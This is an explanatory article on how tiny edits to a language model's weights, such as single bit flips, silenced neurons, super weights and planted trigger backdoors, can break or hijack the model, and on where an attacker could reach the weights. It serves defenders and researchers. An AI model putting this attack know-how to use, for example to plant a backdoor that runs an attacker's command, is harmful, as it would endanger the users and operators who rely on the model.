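# Small weight edits that change a language model's behaviour, and how to detect them

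## Neurons, weights and bits: what can be altered

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. The code that runs it is short and similar across models. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed. A weight edit is a deliberate change to those numbers. Ordinary training also changes weights, but it changes nearly all of them at once and by small amounts. Since 2017, researchers have found that changing very few weights, sometimes only a single bit of one weight, can ruin a network's output. Later work on language models used small edits to plant false statements or weaken refusals.

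This matters in practice because other people can copy and modify a model's weights after its developers release them. Companies and private users download models from public hubs, often in versions that a third party has compressed or retrained, and then give them access to files, passwords and a command line. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited fewer than ten neurons in a released model. The resulting agent worked normally until a chosen string appeared in its input, then issued a command of the attacker's choosing. To judge how small that edit is, readers need to know what a neuron is, and researchers use the word loosely.

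### Inside a transformer layer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each vector passes through a stack of layers, typically several dozen. In each layer, an attention block first adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a feed-forward block then adds an update computed from that vector alone. Researchers call the vector the residual stream because the layers add to it rather than replacing it. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

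Neurons live in the feed-forward block. Most current models use a gated version of this block, which Shazeer described in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020):

h = φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

output = W_down h

Here x is the residual-stream vector for one token after rescaling, and it has D coordinates. W_gate and W_up are weight matrices with N rows and D columns, so multiplying x by either one gives N numbers. The function φ maps large negative numbers to nearly zero and leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged; in Meta's Llama models it is φ(z) = z/(1 + e^−z). The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The result, h, has N coordinates. W_down, which has D rows and N columns, turns h back into a vector of length D, which the layer adds to the residual stream.

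Each coordinate of h is a neuron, and the value it takes for a particular token is its activation. A neuron comes with three sets of weights: its row of W_gate, its row of W_up and its column of W_down. If g, u and d stand for these three vectors, the activation is

a = φ(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a × d to the residual stream. The block's whole output is the sum of these contributions over all N neurons. Suppose g·x is 3 and u·x is 2. The activation is then about 5.7. If g·x falls to −6, the activation shrinks to about −0.03 and the neuron contributes next to nothing.

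Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that reversing the signs of both u and d in this formula leaves the neuron's output exactly the same. An edit can therefore change thousands of stored weights without affecting the model's output. Comparing the edited file with the original would reveal the change, but no test of the model's behaviour could.

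### Changing a weight and changing an activation

Weights are stored in a file or in memory, whereas activations exist only while the model runs. Anyone who controls the running program can overwrite activations without changing the file, and many papers about attacks on "neurons" do this. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) set chosen activations to zero during a run and found that zeroing three was enough to make a model with 72 billion weights collapse. They counted over 1.1 billion neurons in that model. A model of that size has only a few million coordinates of the kind defined above, across all its layers, so their "neuron" must be something broader, and their counts are not directly comparable with those of Zeng and colleagues.

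Setting every entry of d to zero silences a neuron, because a × d is then zero for any a. The edited model behaves on every input just as the original would with that activation held at zero. Holding a neuron at some other constant is nearly as simple. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) notes that this is equivalent to removing the neuron and adjusting the bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its result. Some language models have no bias terms in the feed-forward block, so in those models the edit would need an extra entry in the file.

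In other cases the two differ, mainly because a program can make its interference depend on the situation. It can suppress a neuron for one user or one token and then restore it, whereas an edited file gives everyone the same weights. Activation steering adds a vector to the residual stream at run time to push the model towards some trait, and a weight edit can reproduce some forms of it. If the added vector is always the same, one can fold it into the stored weights. *WAQS* (2026) extends this to additions that vary with the input, provided that they are affine (a fixed matrix times the current activation, plus a constant). For more complicated rules, the program generally has to recalculate the addition at every token, and no simple edit to the existing weights reproduces it.

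Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out how closely the two can imitate each other. Shift the block's input by a small amount Δx and its output changes by approximately

W_down [ φ′(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x) ⊙ (W_gate Δx) + φ(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up Δx) ]

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Now leave x alone and make small edits to the three matrices. The change has the same form, with (ΔW_gate)x in place of W_gate Δx and (ΔW_up)x in place of W_up Δx, plus one new term, (ΔW_down)h. A nudge before the block therefore cannot account for edits to W_down, while a nudge after the block can.

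A weight edit matches steering only for small changes, and even then not exactly. An edit inside a block doesn't change the part of the residual stream that bypasses the block, whereas steering after the layer changes both parts together. In practice the gap can be small. When Adila and colleagues trained a steering rule with 0.04% as many adjustable numbers as the model has weights, the steered model's accuracy came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full retraining on average.

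Editing a weight changes the model file, so a defender can look for the edit there. Interference at run time alters the program but leaves the file intact, so even a perfect check of the weights will miss it.

### How a computer stores a weight

Training mostly uses a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ZipCCL*, give its layout: one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the mantissa, which holds the significant digits. The value is

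(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.mantissa

The number 0.15625, for example, equals 1.25 × 2^−3. Its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 124, and its mantissa bits are 0100000, which encode the 0.25 in 1.25. The next larger number in bfloat16 is about 0.1572, so the format keeps only two or three significant digits. Google designed it for its own machine-learning chips. It is imprecise, but it covers the same range of values as the older 32-bit format, as *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) explains. Because of this wide range, flipping one exponent bit can make a weight astronomically large, while flipping a mantissa bit never changes it by more than half.

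To save memory, operators often quantize a model before they serve it, which means storing each weight as a small integer. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple 8-bit scheme. It divides the largest absolute value in a matrix by 127 to get a scale Δ, then divides every weight by Δ and rounds to the nearest integer. If the largest weight is 0.635, then Δ is 0.005, and 0.15625 becomes the integer 31. The model multiplies 31 by Δ and computes with 0.155. Eight bits cover the integers from −128 to 127, so a flip in the stored integer can only move this weight within the range −0.64 to 0.635. The scale is also a stored number, so an integrity check has to cover it too.

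### From one bit to the whole model

The table is for a model with eight billion weights, D = 4,096 and N = 12,288, which are typical dimensions for that size. For each kind of edit, it gives the largest number of stored weights that the edit alters and how many numbers are needed to specify the new values.

| Edit | Stored weights altered | Numbers that specify it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | 1 | none, beyond the choice of bit |
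| One weight | 1 | 1 |
| One neuron | 12,288 | 12,288 |
| Rank-one change to one feed-forward matrix | about 50 million | 16,384 |
| Rank-16 change to the same matrix | about 50 million | 262,144 |
| Full fine-tuning | about 8 billion | about 8 billion |

A rank-one change, the simplest low-rank edit, takes two vectors, v and k, and adds v_i × k_j to the weight in row i and column j. Two short lists of numbers therefore alter every entry of the matrix in a fixed pattern. *Steer2Edit* (2026) converts steering vectors into permanent edits of this form. LoRA, the most popular parameter-efficient fine-tuning method, adds up several such changes, often 16. Whether a rank-one edit counts as small depends on the measure, because it takes few numbers to describe but would show up as fifty million differences in a comparison with the original file.

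The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Quantization changes nearly every weight in a model but is meant to preserve its behaviour. Zeng and colleagues edited seven neurons in an eight-billion-weight model. At the dimensions above, those neurons account for at most 86,016 weights, or about 0.001% of the total.

### Prompts, training data and weights

Most public discussion of attacks on language models is about prompts. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. This leaves the weights unchanged, and because the attack has to arrive with the input, whoever controls the input can try to filter it out. Zeng and colleagues contrast this with a planted backdoor, whose trigger can be harmless text, such as a date or the name of a repository, that contains no instruction for a filter to catch.

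Poisoning the training data is closer to a direct weight edit, since its effects end up in the weights. The attacker adds examples to the data, and when someone trains on them, the training process determines which weights change and by how much. A direct edit requires no poisoned data or training run, but it does require write access to the model file or to the memory that holds it. Some attacks don't fit neatly into either category, such as *FooBaR* (2021), which plants a backdoor by causing faults while a network is still in training.

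Knowing what to change in a model is separate from having write access to it. Under white-box access, the attacker knows the model's architecture and every weight, and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error responds to each weight. *SBFA* (2025), a study of one-bit edits to language models, assumes white-box access, which anyone can get for a model with published weights by downloading it. Grey-box access means partial knowledge. Wang and colleagues apply the term to an attacker who knows which public language model is built into an image-reading system, but not the weights of the finished system. The attacker in *Invisible Hands* (2025) needs no weights, gradients or data. In all these cases, an attacker who knows what to change may still be unable to change it. Wang and colleagues flip their bits in software and leave flipping them in hardware out of scope.

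### From image classifiers to language models

The field began with hardware faults. Engineers had long known that a well-placed fault in a chip can expose a cryptographic key, and in *Fault injection attack on deep neural network* (2017), Liu, Wei and colleagues studied what faults could do to an image classifier. One of their two attacks altered a single bias term to push the network towards a wrong class. They simulated the faults, and Breier and colleagues later used a laser to cause faults in a laboratory, according to *DeepNcode* (2024), which credits Liu and colleagues with the first work of this kind. *Fault Sneaking Attack* (2019) added the goal of stealth, which meant making the network misclassify chosen images without changing how it classified the others, while modifying it as little as possible.

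Few people found this alarming at first, because neural networks were thought to tolerate damage well. In an earlier experiment, randomly corrupting 2,600 of a classifier's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Others had tested the average case, so Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, tested the worst case on 19 image classifiers with 32-bit floating-point weights. They flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in the eight smallest models and checked a subset in the larger ones. In a typical model, between 40% and 50% of the weights contained at least one bit that, when flipped alone, cut accuracy by more than a tenth. Most models had a weight in which a single flip cut accuracy by over 90%. They also studied Rowhammer, a way of flipping bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, though they simulated it from records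 of how 12 real memory setups behave.

Quantization protects a network much better against random bit flips than against flips chosen by an attacker with white-box access. Hong and colleagues found that on a handwritten-digit task, quantization and a more extreme form of rounding cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to 1 or 2%. Because of this apparent protection, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) attacked quantized networks in *Bit-Flip Attack*. On ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, with 8-bit weights, 100 random flips lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Thirteen chosen flips, out of 93 million bits, lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among a thousand classes.

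From 2024, researchers applied these methods to language models, which give an attacker more possible goals than a classifier, which can only be made to pick a wrong label. *TFL* (2026) aims to make a model produce a specific falsehood, typically with fewer than 50 bit flips, while keeping its answers to unrelated questions correct. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) aims to make a model keep generating text until it reaches the length limit. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026), the first study of its kind, examines attacks on models whose output other software executes.

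## Why a few weights can matter so much

The damage from changing a weight depends on how far its value moves and on the size of the numbers the model multiplies it by. Flipping one bit can shift a weight by less than one per cent, while flipping another bit of the same weight turns it into a number with 37 digits. A few of the values inside a running model are thousands of times larger than the rest, and a weight that helps to produce one of them has far more influence than its size suggests.

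### How far one flipped bit moves a weight

A bfloat16 weight of 2^−6, or 0.015625, has an exponent field of 121, since 121 − 127 = −6. In binary, 121 is 01111001. Flipping the leading 0 adds 128 to the field, and the weight becomes 2^(249 − 127) = 2^122, or about 5 × 10^36. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit multiplies the original weight by 1 + 1/128, an increase of 0.8%.

| Bit flipped in the weight 0.015625 | New value |
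|---|---|
| Sign | −0.015625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 5.3 × 10^36 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 8.5 × 10^−22 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0234 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.0157 |

An exponent flip that turns a 1 into a 0 shrinks the weight, so only some exponent flips are explosive. The highest bit is the dangerous one because it is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 2, and that covers nearly all of them. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128. (A weight between 1 and 2 becomes infinity or an invalid value instead.)

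Bit flips affect quantized weights differently. *Rotated Robustness* (Liu and Chen, 2026) studies an 8-bit format in which the highest bit of each integer counts for −128 and the other seven count for 64, 32 and so on down to 1. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 3 (00000011) represents a weight of 0.03. Flipping the highest bit changes the integer to 3 − 128 = −125 and the weight to −1.25, while flipping the lowest bit changes the weight to 0.02. A weight of −1.25 is extreme for that matrix, but its magnitude is far smaller than 10^36.

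### From a changed weight to a changed prediction

A neuron sums thousands of products, which is enough to make most changes to a single weight harmless. Suppose a neuron's row g of W_gate has 4,096 weights of size 2^−6, the entries of x are all about 1 in size, and the signs are random. The sum g·x is then typically about √4096 × 2^−6 = 1 in size. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit of one weight changes the sum by about 0.0001, and flipping its sign changes it by about 0.03. The neuron is also only one of about 12,000 in its block, and if g·x is well below zero, its activation stays near zero after either flip. But flipping the weight's highest exponent bit makes its product far larger than the other 4,095 combined.

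The textbook way to estimate the effect on the whole model starts from the loss, L, which is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. (Papers usually report perplexity, which is e^L. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.) For a small change Δw to one weight,

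ΔL ≈ (∂L/∂w) · Δw

where ∂L/∂w is the gradient, the slope of the loss as that weight varies. Say the gradient is 0.01. For the lowest mantissa bit, Δw is 0.00012 and the estimated change in loss is about a millionth, which is believable. For the 8-bit flip from 0.03 to −1.25, Δw is −1.28 and the formula predicts that the model will get slightly better. For the highest exponent bit it predicts a loss of 5 × 10^34. Even a perplexity of 10^24, about as bad as any published collapse, is a loss of only 55.

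The first-order formula fails because it extends a straight line from the weight's current value, but the loss is curved. The next term in the expansion, ½(∂²L/∂w²)(Δw)², grows with the square of the change. Training also pushes the average gradient towards zero, so in a well-trained model the first-order term may be the smaller of the two even for moderate changes. For very large changes, adding a few more terms doesn't help. Gates open or close, normalization rescales activations, and numbers overflow, and the slope at the starting point doesn't reflect any of these effects.

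When a matrix multiplies an input entry x_j by a weight, changing the weight by Δw changes the matrix's output by exactly x_j · Δw. Liu and Chen found one input entry in OPT-125M, a small open model, that reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. The same weight change therefore shifts the output at least 30 times as much if the weight multiplies the large entry rather than one of these typical entries. Larger models contain much more extreme cases.

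### The super weight

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight of Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70% to 35%, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. They then restored that weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which were larger than it. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point from the original, and perplexity rose to 6.08.

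They called the weight a super weight. The other models they examined had between one and six each, always in W_down and usually in an early layer. A model without its super weight still produces words, but it predicts them badly. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9%. Fine-tuning the model to follow instructions left the super weights in the same positions, so a fine-tuned copy of a public model probably has the same weak points as the original.

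The exact rule above partly explains this. One neuron in the early layer has a fairly large activation, which the super weight multiplies, and the product adds an enormous value to a single coordinate of the residual stream. Zeroing the super weight cut that value by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the value by hand but left the weight at zero, accuracy recovered to about 50%, regaining roughly two-fifths of what the model had lost. The enormous value therefore explains only part of the weight's importance. The weight also acts on every other token, where its effect is less noticeable.

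Two years later, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment on five models for which Yu and colleagues had published super weights, and all five collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell much less, from 73% to 61%, so a multiple-choice score can hide severe damage. In five other models, they zeroed the largest weights instead, with no measurable effect. They took this as evidence that the phenomenon is not universal. But Yu and colleagues had already shown that size doesn't identify a super weight, so those five models may still have some.

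They also trained between 100 and 8,192 supposed super weights in OLMo-1B while freezing everything else, and accuracy fell to chance. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy from 61% to 64%. Yu and colleagues had listed only two super weights in that model, so most of the supposed super weights were probably ordinary large weights, and the comparison is weaker evidence about super weights than the paper's title suggests. It does show that training only weights a model depends on can be a poor way to teach it something new.

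### Massive activations

Researchers noticed the enormous values before anyone traced them to a weight. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined the residual stream of Llama-2-7B as it processed short sentences. A typical entry had a size of 0.2, but up to four entries out of about 40,000 were far larger, the largest above 2,600. The researchers named these entries massive activations. A massive activation is an entry of the residual stream, to which every neuron in a block can contribute, and not the activation of one neuron.

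Massive activations appear in the same few coordinates whatever the text, mostly at the first token or at punctuation. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations to zero, accuracy fell from 69% to 37% and perplexity became infinite. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect, and neither did replacing the massive ones with their averages over other texts. The model evidently depends on them as constants, and they carry almost no information about the text.

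Outlier features, which Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, are much milder and more widespread than massive activations. An outlier feature is a coordinate that exceeds a set size, usually 6, for many tokens and in many layers. Llama-2-7B has ten such coordinates, and none of them holds massive activations. An outlier feature amplifies the error from a corrupted weight at many tokens, while a massive activation amplifies it at only a few.

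Gated neurons are well suited to producing a value as large as 2,600, even in a network that rescales its own values. When g·x is large and positive, φ leaves it almost unchanged, so the activation is close to (g·x) × (u·x). If g and u also point in nearly the same direction, doubling the input along that direction quadruples the activation. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports this arrangement in an early feed-forward block of Llama-2-7B, where a few unusually large entries of W_down then multiply the result.

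Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, accept that squared growth and a few columns of W_down produce massive activations, but they dispute what triggers them. They checked six models and found that φ left the relevant values nearly unchanged in only one. In all six, a single coordinate of the block's input determined whether a massive activation appeared. When they fed the block random numbers, the output spiked if the largest number was in that coordinate but not if they moved it to another. They still derive squared growth, because as one coordinate of x becomes very large, each neuron either shuts off or grows as the square of that coordinate, depending on the sign of its weight in W_gate. In Llama-3.2-1B, one neuron out of 8,192 dominates the result almost completely.

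Once the spike exists, it stays in the residual stream until some layer subtracts it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the middle layers change the spike's coordinates by amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike itself. Near the end of the network, one or a few blocks cancel the spike by adding almost the same value with the opposite sign.

In between, the spike affects every block through normalization. Before a block uses the residual-stream vector r, the model rescales it, leaving aside some learned constants, to

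x = √D · r / ‖r‖

where ‖r‖ is the vector's length. Let D be 4,096 and every entry of r be 0.2 in size. The length is 12.8 and each rescaled entry is 1. Now raise one entry to 2,000. The length is about 2,000, the large entry becomes 64, and each of the others becomes 0.0064. Everything else that the vector held is still there, but the block receives it more than 150 times fainter.

A token with a spike therefore looks almost the same to every later block, whichever word it is. Each attention head, one of several units that work in parallel within a block, has to divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens. Many heads make use of the spike token's sameness by putting their surplus attention on it, and researchers call such a token an attention sink. If an edit removes the spike, heads in dozens of layers lose their sink at once, which would explain why a change in one early layer can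 ruin the whole model.

A flipped exponent bit can cause the opposite failure by creating a spike. A weight of 10^36 puts a value so large into the residual stream that normalization shrinks the token's other entries to practically zero. Squaring a number that large also overflows 32-bit arithmetic, so the next block may receive only zeros or invalid values.

### Silencing "critical" neurons

In the experiment already mentioned, Qin and colleagues asked how few "neurons" they had to silence to raise a model's perplexity at least tenfold. Across 21 models from the Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek, Phi and Qwen families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion weights, the number ranged from 3 to 45.

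| Model | Silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6 × 10^21 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 5.41 | 3.9 million |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

The paper's table shows the perplexity of a 72-billion-weight model rising by a factor of about 2,000. The paper's summary describes that model's rise as "by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but in the table the rise of about 20 orders is for Gemma-7B. The smaller rise still ruined the 72-billion-weight model, which scored zero on all seven further tests, as did the two other models of about 70 billion weights on which the team ran them.

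Most of the critical "neurons" were outputs of W_down. Silencing one of these outputs for every token has the same effect as zeroing a whole row of the matrix. Silencing three in a large model is therefore a much bigger edit than removing a super weight, because it is equivalent to zeroing tens of thousands of weights.

Silencing one neuron in a critical set usually had little effect. As the team silenced more of them, perplexity stayed near normal and then rose sharply. They suggest that the critical neurons form a tightly coupled circuit. Normalization offers a simpler explanation, at least where massive activations are involved. These tend to occur in several coordinates at once, so if an edit removes one, the others still account for most of the vector's length. Removing the last one shortens the vector by a factor of 100 or more, and it then looks like any other token's vector.

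The study also effectively tested the first-order estimate. The team ranked neurons by gradient and silenced up to the top 1,000. Perplexity rose modestly and then levelled off, so the top of the ranking did not include the neurons that mattered.

### Networks are redundant too

Plenty of evidence shows that neural networks can tolerate large changes to their weights. According to Subramanian and colleagues, Jaiswal and colleagues found in 2023 that deleting the smallest 30% to 50% of a language model's weights, with no retraining, does little harm to performance. Performance collapses when the deleted share passes a certain threshold. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped random sign bits in 48 image classifiers, and in many of them even 100,000 flips had no consistent effect on accuracy.

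By contrast, the same paper reports that two chosen sign flips cut the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with 30 billion weights, from 78% to zero. Both results can be true because a random change is unlikely to hit an important weight. If a model with 7 billion weights has one super weight, a change to a single random weight has a 1 in 7 billion chance of hitting it.

Enough random flips, though, can occasionally cause the damage an attacker would cause on purpose. In 500 trials, Liu and Chen flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M at a rate of three in ten thousand, or roughly 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed at or below 100 in 474 trials and went higher in the other 26, once reaching 6,442. When they examined some of the worst trials, they found single flips that could reproduce the collapse alone. All of these flips were in weights that multiply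 the same unusually large input entry, while tens of thousands of flips elsewhere had done little damage.

However, the evidence for redundancy comes from edits that can change a weight by only a limited amount, such as deleting a small weight, flipping a sign or flipping a bit of an 8-bit integer. In bfloat16, flipping the highest exponent bit can raise a weight to around 10^36, which would ruin the output from almost any position in the network. One bit in 16 is a highest exponent bit, so a hundred random flips would include at least one with a probability of 99.8%. The results of Hong and colleagues on 32-bit image classifiers fit this. Redundancy seems to protect a model against limited changes in most places, but it offers little protection against extremely large changes anywhere in the network.

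### Why some models are more fragile than others

The storage format is one reason. A model's size is a poor guide to how easily it breaks. In Qin and colleagues' results, a model with 72 billion weights collapsed after losing 3 "neurons", while a 32-billion-weight model in the same family collapsed after losing 45. Models vary even more in how much they depend on massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set these activations to zero in a broad range of models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text.

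| Model | Perplexity before | After zeroing massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 5.76 | none found |

Models from the same developer can fall at opposite ends of this table, so how they are built or trained must matter. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested this by training Llama-style models with 7 billion weights from scratch, changing one choice at a time. The standard design produced a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Adding a normalization step at the output of each block reduced the largest activation to 520 and perplexity to 9.8. Replacing normalization with a bounded function instead gave 153 and 10.0. Massive activations thus look like an unnecessary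 by-product of a common design. Some proposed defences build on this by spreading large values over many coordinates.

The extra normalization step does not guarantee small activations. Owen and colleagues point out that Google's Gemma 3 models normalize the outputs of their blocks and still produce activations too large for the 16-bit float16 format, apparently because of that step. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured the size of the spikes but not the effect of removing them, so their results do not show that a model with small spikes is robust.

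Training settings also matter, but researchers haven't yet worked out how. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes the growth of these values to weight decay, the routine shrinking of weights during training. But when Sun, Canziani and colleagues switched weight decay off, their largest activation more than tripled.

Other kinds of language model also depend heavily on a few components. LLaDA-8B, which works by diffusion (filling in a masked text over several passes), has one coordinate that dominates at every position. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that removing it made the model repeat itself whatever the prompt, while removing the largest coordinate of Llama-3.1-8B only slightly reduced accuracy on a small set of arithmetic problems. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks,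 *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identified a very small number of blocks that play a pivotal role.

Owen and colleagues searched for a feature that would predict which models are harmed by removing their massive activations. They found one weak pattern. Removal tended to do more harm when the activations rose abruptly in the first layers, stayed flat and fell abruptly at the end. Gemma-7B, the model harmed most, doesn't fit this pattern. For now, the only reliable way to learn whether a model depends on its massive activations is to remove them and measure the damage.

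## Where an attacker could reach the weights

The experiments above mostly assumed write access to the weights, but a real attacker has to get it first. Between training and use, a model's weights pass through several machines, often owned by different companies, and on each machine someone can change them. Where an attacker gets in determines how many people an edit affects, how long it lasts and which checks could find it.

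### From the developer's storage to the GPU

A developer writes the finished weights to its own storage. If it releases them, it uploads the files to a public hub such as Hugging Face. A user's server downloads the developer's files, or a version that a third party has modified, and saves them to disk. When the model starts, the server reads the files into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its main processor. It then copies the weights to the memory of a GPU, the graphics processor that does most of the arithmetic. The weights of a closed model stay on machines that the developer owns or rents.

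| Where the weights are | Who could write to them | How long a change lasts | Whom it affects | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's storage | Engineers with write permission, or an intruder using their accounts | For good, since later copies inherit it | All users of that release | A hash recorded when training ended |
| Public hub | The account that published the files, anyone who takes it over, the hub's staff | Until someone replaces the files | Everyone who downloads that version | The original developer's signature or published hash |
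| Download | Whoever runs a mirror or cache, or can break the encrypted connection | Until the next clean download | One company, or all users of the mirror | A hash obtained from a separate source |
| Server's disk | Administrators, and malicious software with their rights | Until someone replaces the file | Users of every server that loads it | A fresh hash before each load |
| Host memory | The operating system, the hypervisor, some attached devices | Usually until the next load from disk | Users whose requests reach that server | A check of the weights in memory |
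| GPU memory | The program serving the model, any code inside it, the GPU's driver | Until the next load | Users whose requests reach that GPU | A check of the weights in memory |

A signature shows only who approved a file, so a developer who signs a file after someone has tampered with it approves the tampered version. In the last two rows, the attacker alters the copy in memory and leaves the file intact, so any check of the file will pass.

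An edit made early on this path can reach the most people, but it has to survive whatever others do to the model afterwards. In the 8-bit scheme described earlier, with a scale of 0.005, an edit that moves a weight from 0.15625 to 0.157 disappears because both values are stored as the integer 31. A flipped exponent bit can instead wipe out the rest of the matrix. If it turns one weight into 5 × 10^36, the scale for the whole matrix becomes about 4 × 10^34 and every other weight rounds to zero, which the first person to test the quantized model would notice.

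Late edits reach fewer people and can be harder to pin down. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes in bfloat16, more than the 80 gigabytes on a widely used data-centre GPU, so operators split it across a group of GPUs. Changing a weight on one of them can affect every request the group handles. But if the operator runs fifty groups, each with its own copy of the model, and shares requests evenly among them, 98% of requests go to unaltered copies, so a user who gets a strange answer and asks again will probably get a normal one.

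Edits in memory disappear when the server loads the model again from a clean file. On a busy server, that may not happen for weeks. A restart doesn't always remove them, because operating systems keep recently read files in memory and may reuse the altered copy.

People at several organisations could make such edits to a hosted model. Cohere's *Security Model*, written for customers of one such service, lists an infrastructure provider that supplies the machines, a layer of serving software, a model provider and a service operator. Without special protection, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory. It can normally write there too, because it runs the hypervisor, the software that splits a physical machine into virtual ones.

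In confidential computing, the processor encrypts and isolates a virtual machine's memory so that even the hardware's owner cannot access it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the goal as the confidentiality and integrity of data in use. NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs that run large models, has supported confidential computing since its Hopper generation. Under the design in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the platform operator still decides whether the protected machine starts, but never receives the unencrypted weights. The design protects only against attackers outside the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes from its scope a malicious software image from the model provider and vulnerable serving code.

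An attacker could realistically reach the weights through serving code, since a typical serving program imports dozens of open-source packages that all run with its permissions. *Hands Off* (Stojaczyk and Tinoco, 2026), from the security company Stealthium, describes a laboratory test in which a malicious Python module rewrote a model's weights in GPU memory to corrupt its answers. The attacker only needed to run code inside the program, without a hardware flaw or control of the hypervisor. Someone who shares a GPU with the victim might not need to run code inside the program, because they could alter the weights by causing memory faults. The users most at risk from this are those who manage cloud systems, not people with a GPU at home, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

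### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who can write to a bfloat16 model needs very little knowledge to ruin it, because corrupting almost any weight is enough. Changing one kind of answer without affecting the rest takes much more knowledge, because the attacker has to find out which weights influence that answer, how far to move them and what else the change breaks.

If a model's weights are open, an attacker can try out edits on a downloaded copy and measure each one on as many test questions as they like. Failed attempts use only computing time, and the victim never sees them. By the time the attacker touches the real system, they have a short list of weight changes whose effects they have already measured.

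With a closed model, an outsider can send prompts and read the replies but can't see the weights or, usually, the number of layers, their dimensions and the storage format. An attacker therefore can't compute gradients or test an edit beforehand. They would have to experiment on the live system, where a bad guess could produce nonsense replies to customers and prompt an investigation.

Secrecy protects less than this suggests, though. Some closed products are fine-tuned copies of public models and probably share those models' super weights. An attacker who can write to a model's memory can usually read it too, copy the weights and study them elsewhere.

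Theft matters to a model's integrity as well as to its owner's profits, because it gives the thief an exact copy to practise on, just as open weights give one to everyone. Stealing a model requires only read access, so a theft is not evidence that anyone altered the model. Most public discussion of securing weights concerns theft. RAND, an American research institute, published a long report on what it would take to keep a developer's weights from a range of malicious actors. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

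Openness also helps defenders. When thousands of people hold copies of the same file, any of them can compare hashes and notice that one copy differs. Outsiders cannot do this for a closed model, so its users depend on the operator to check.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

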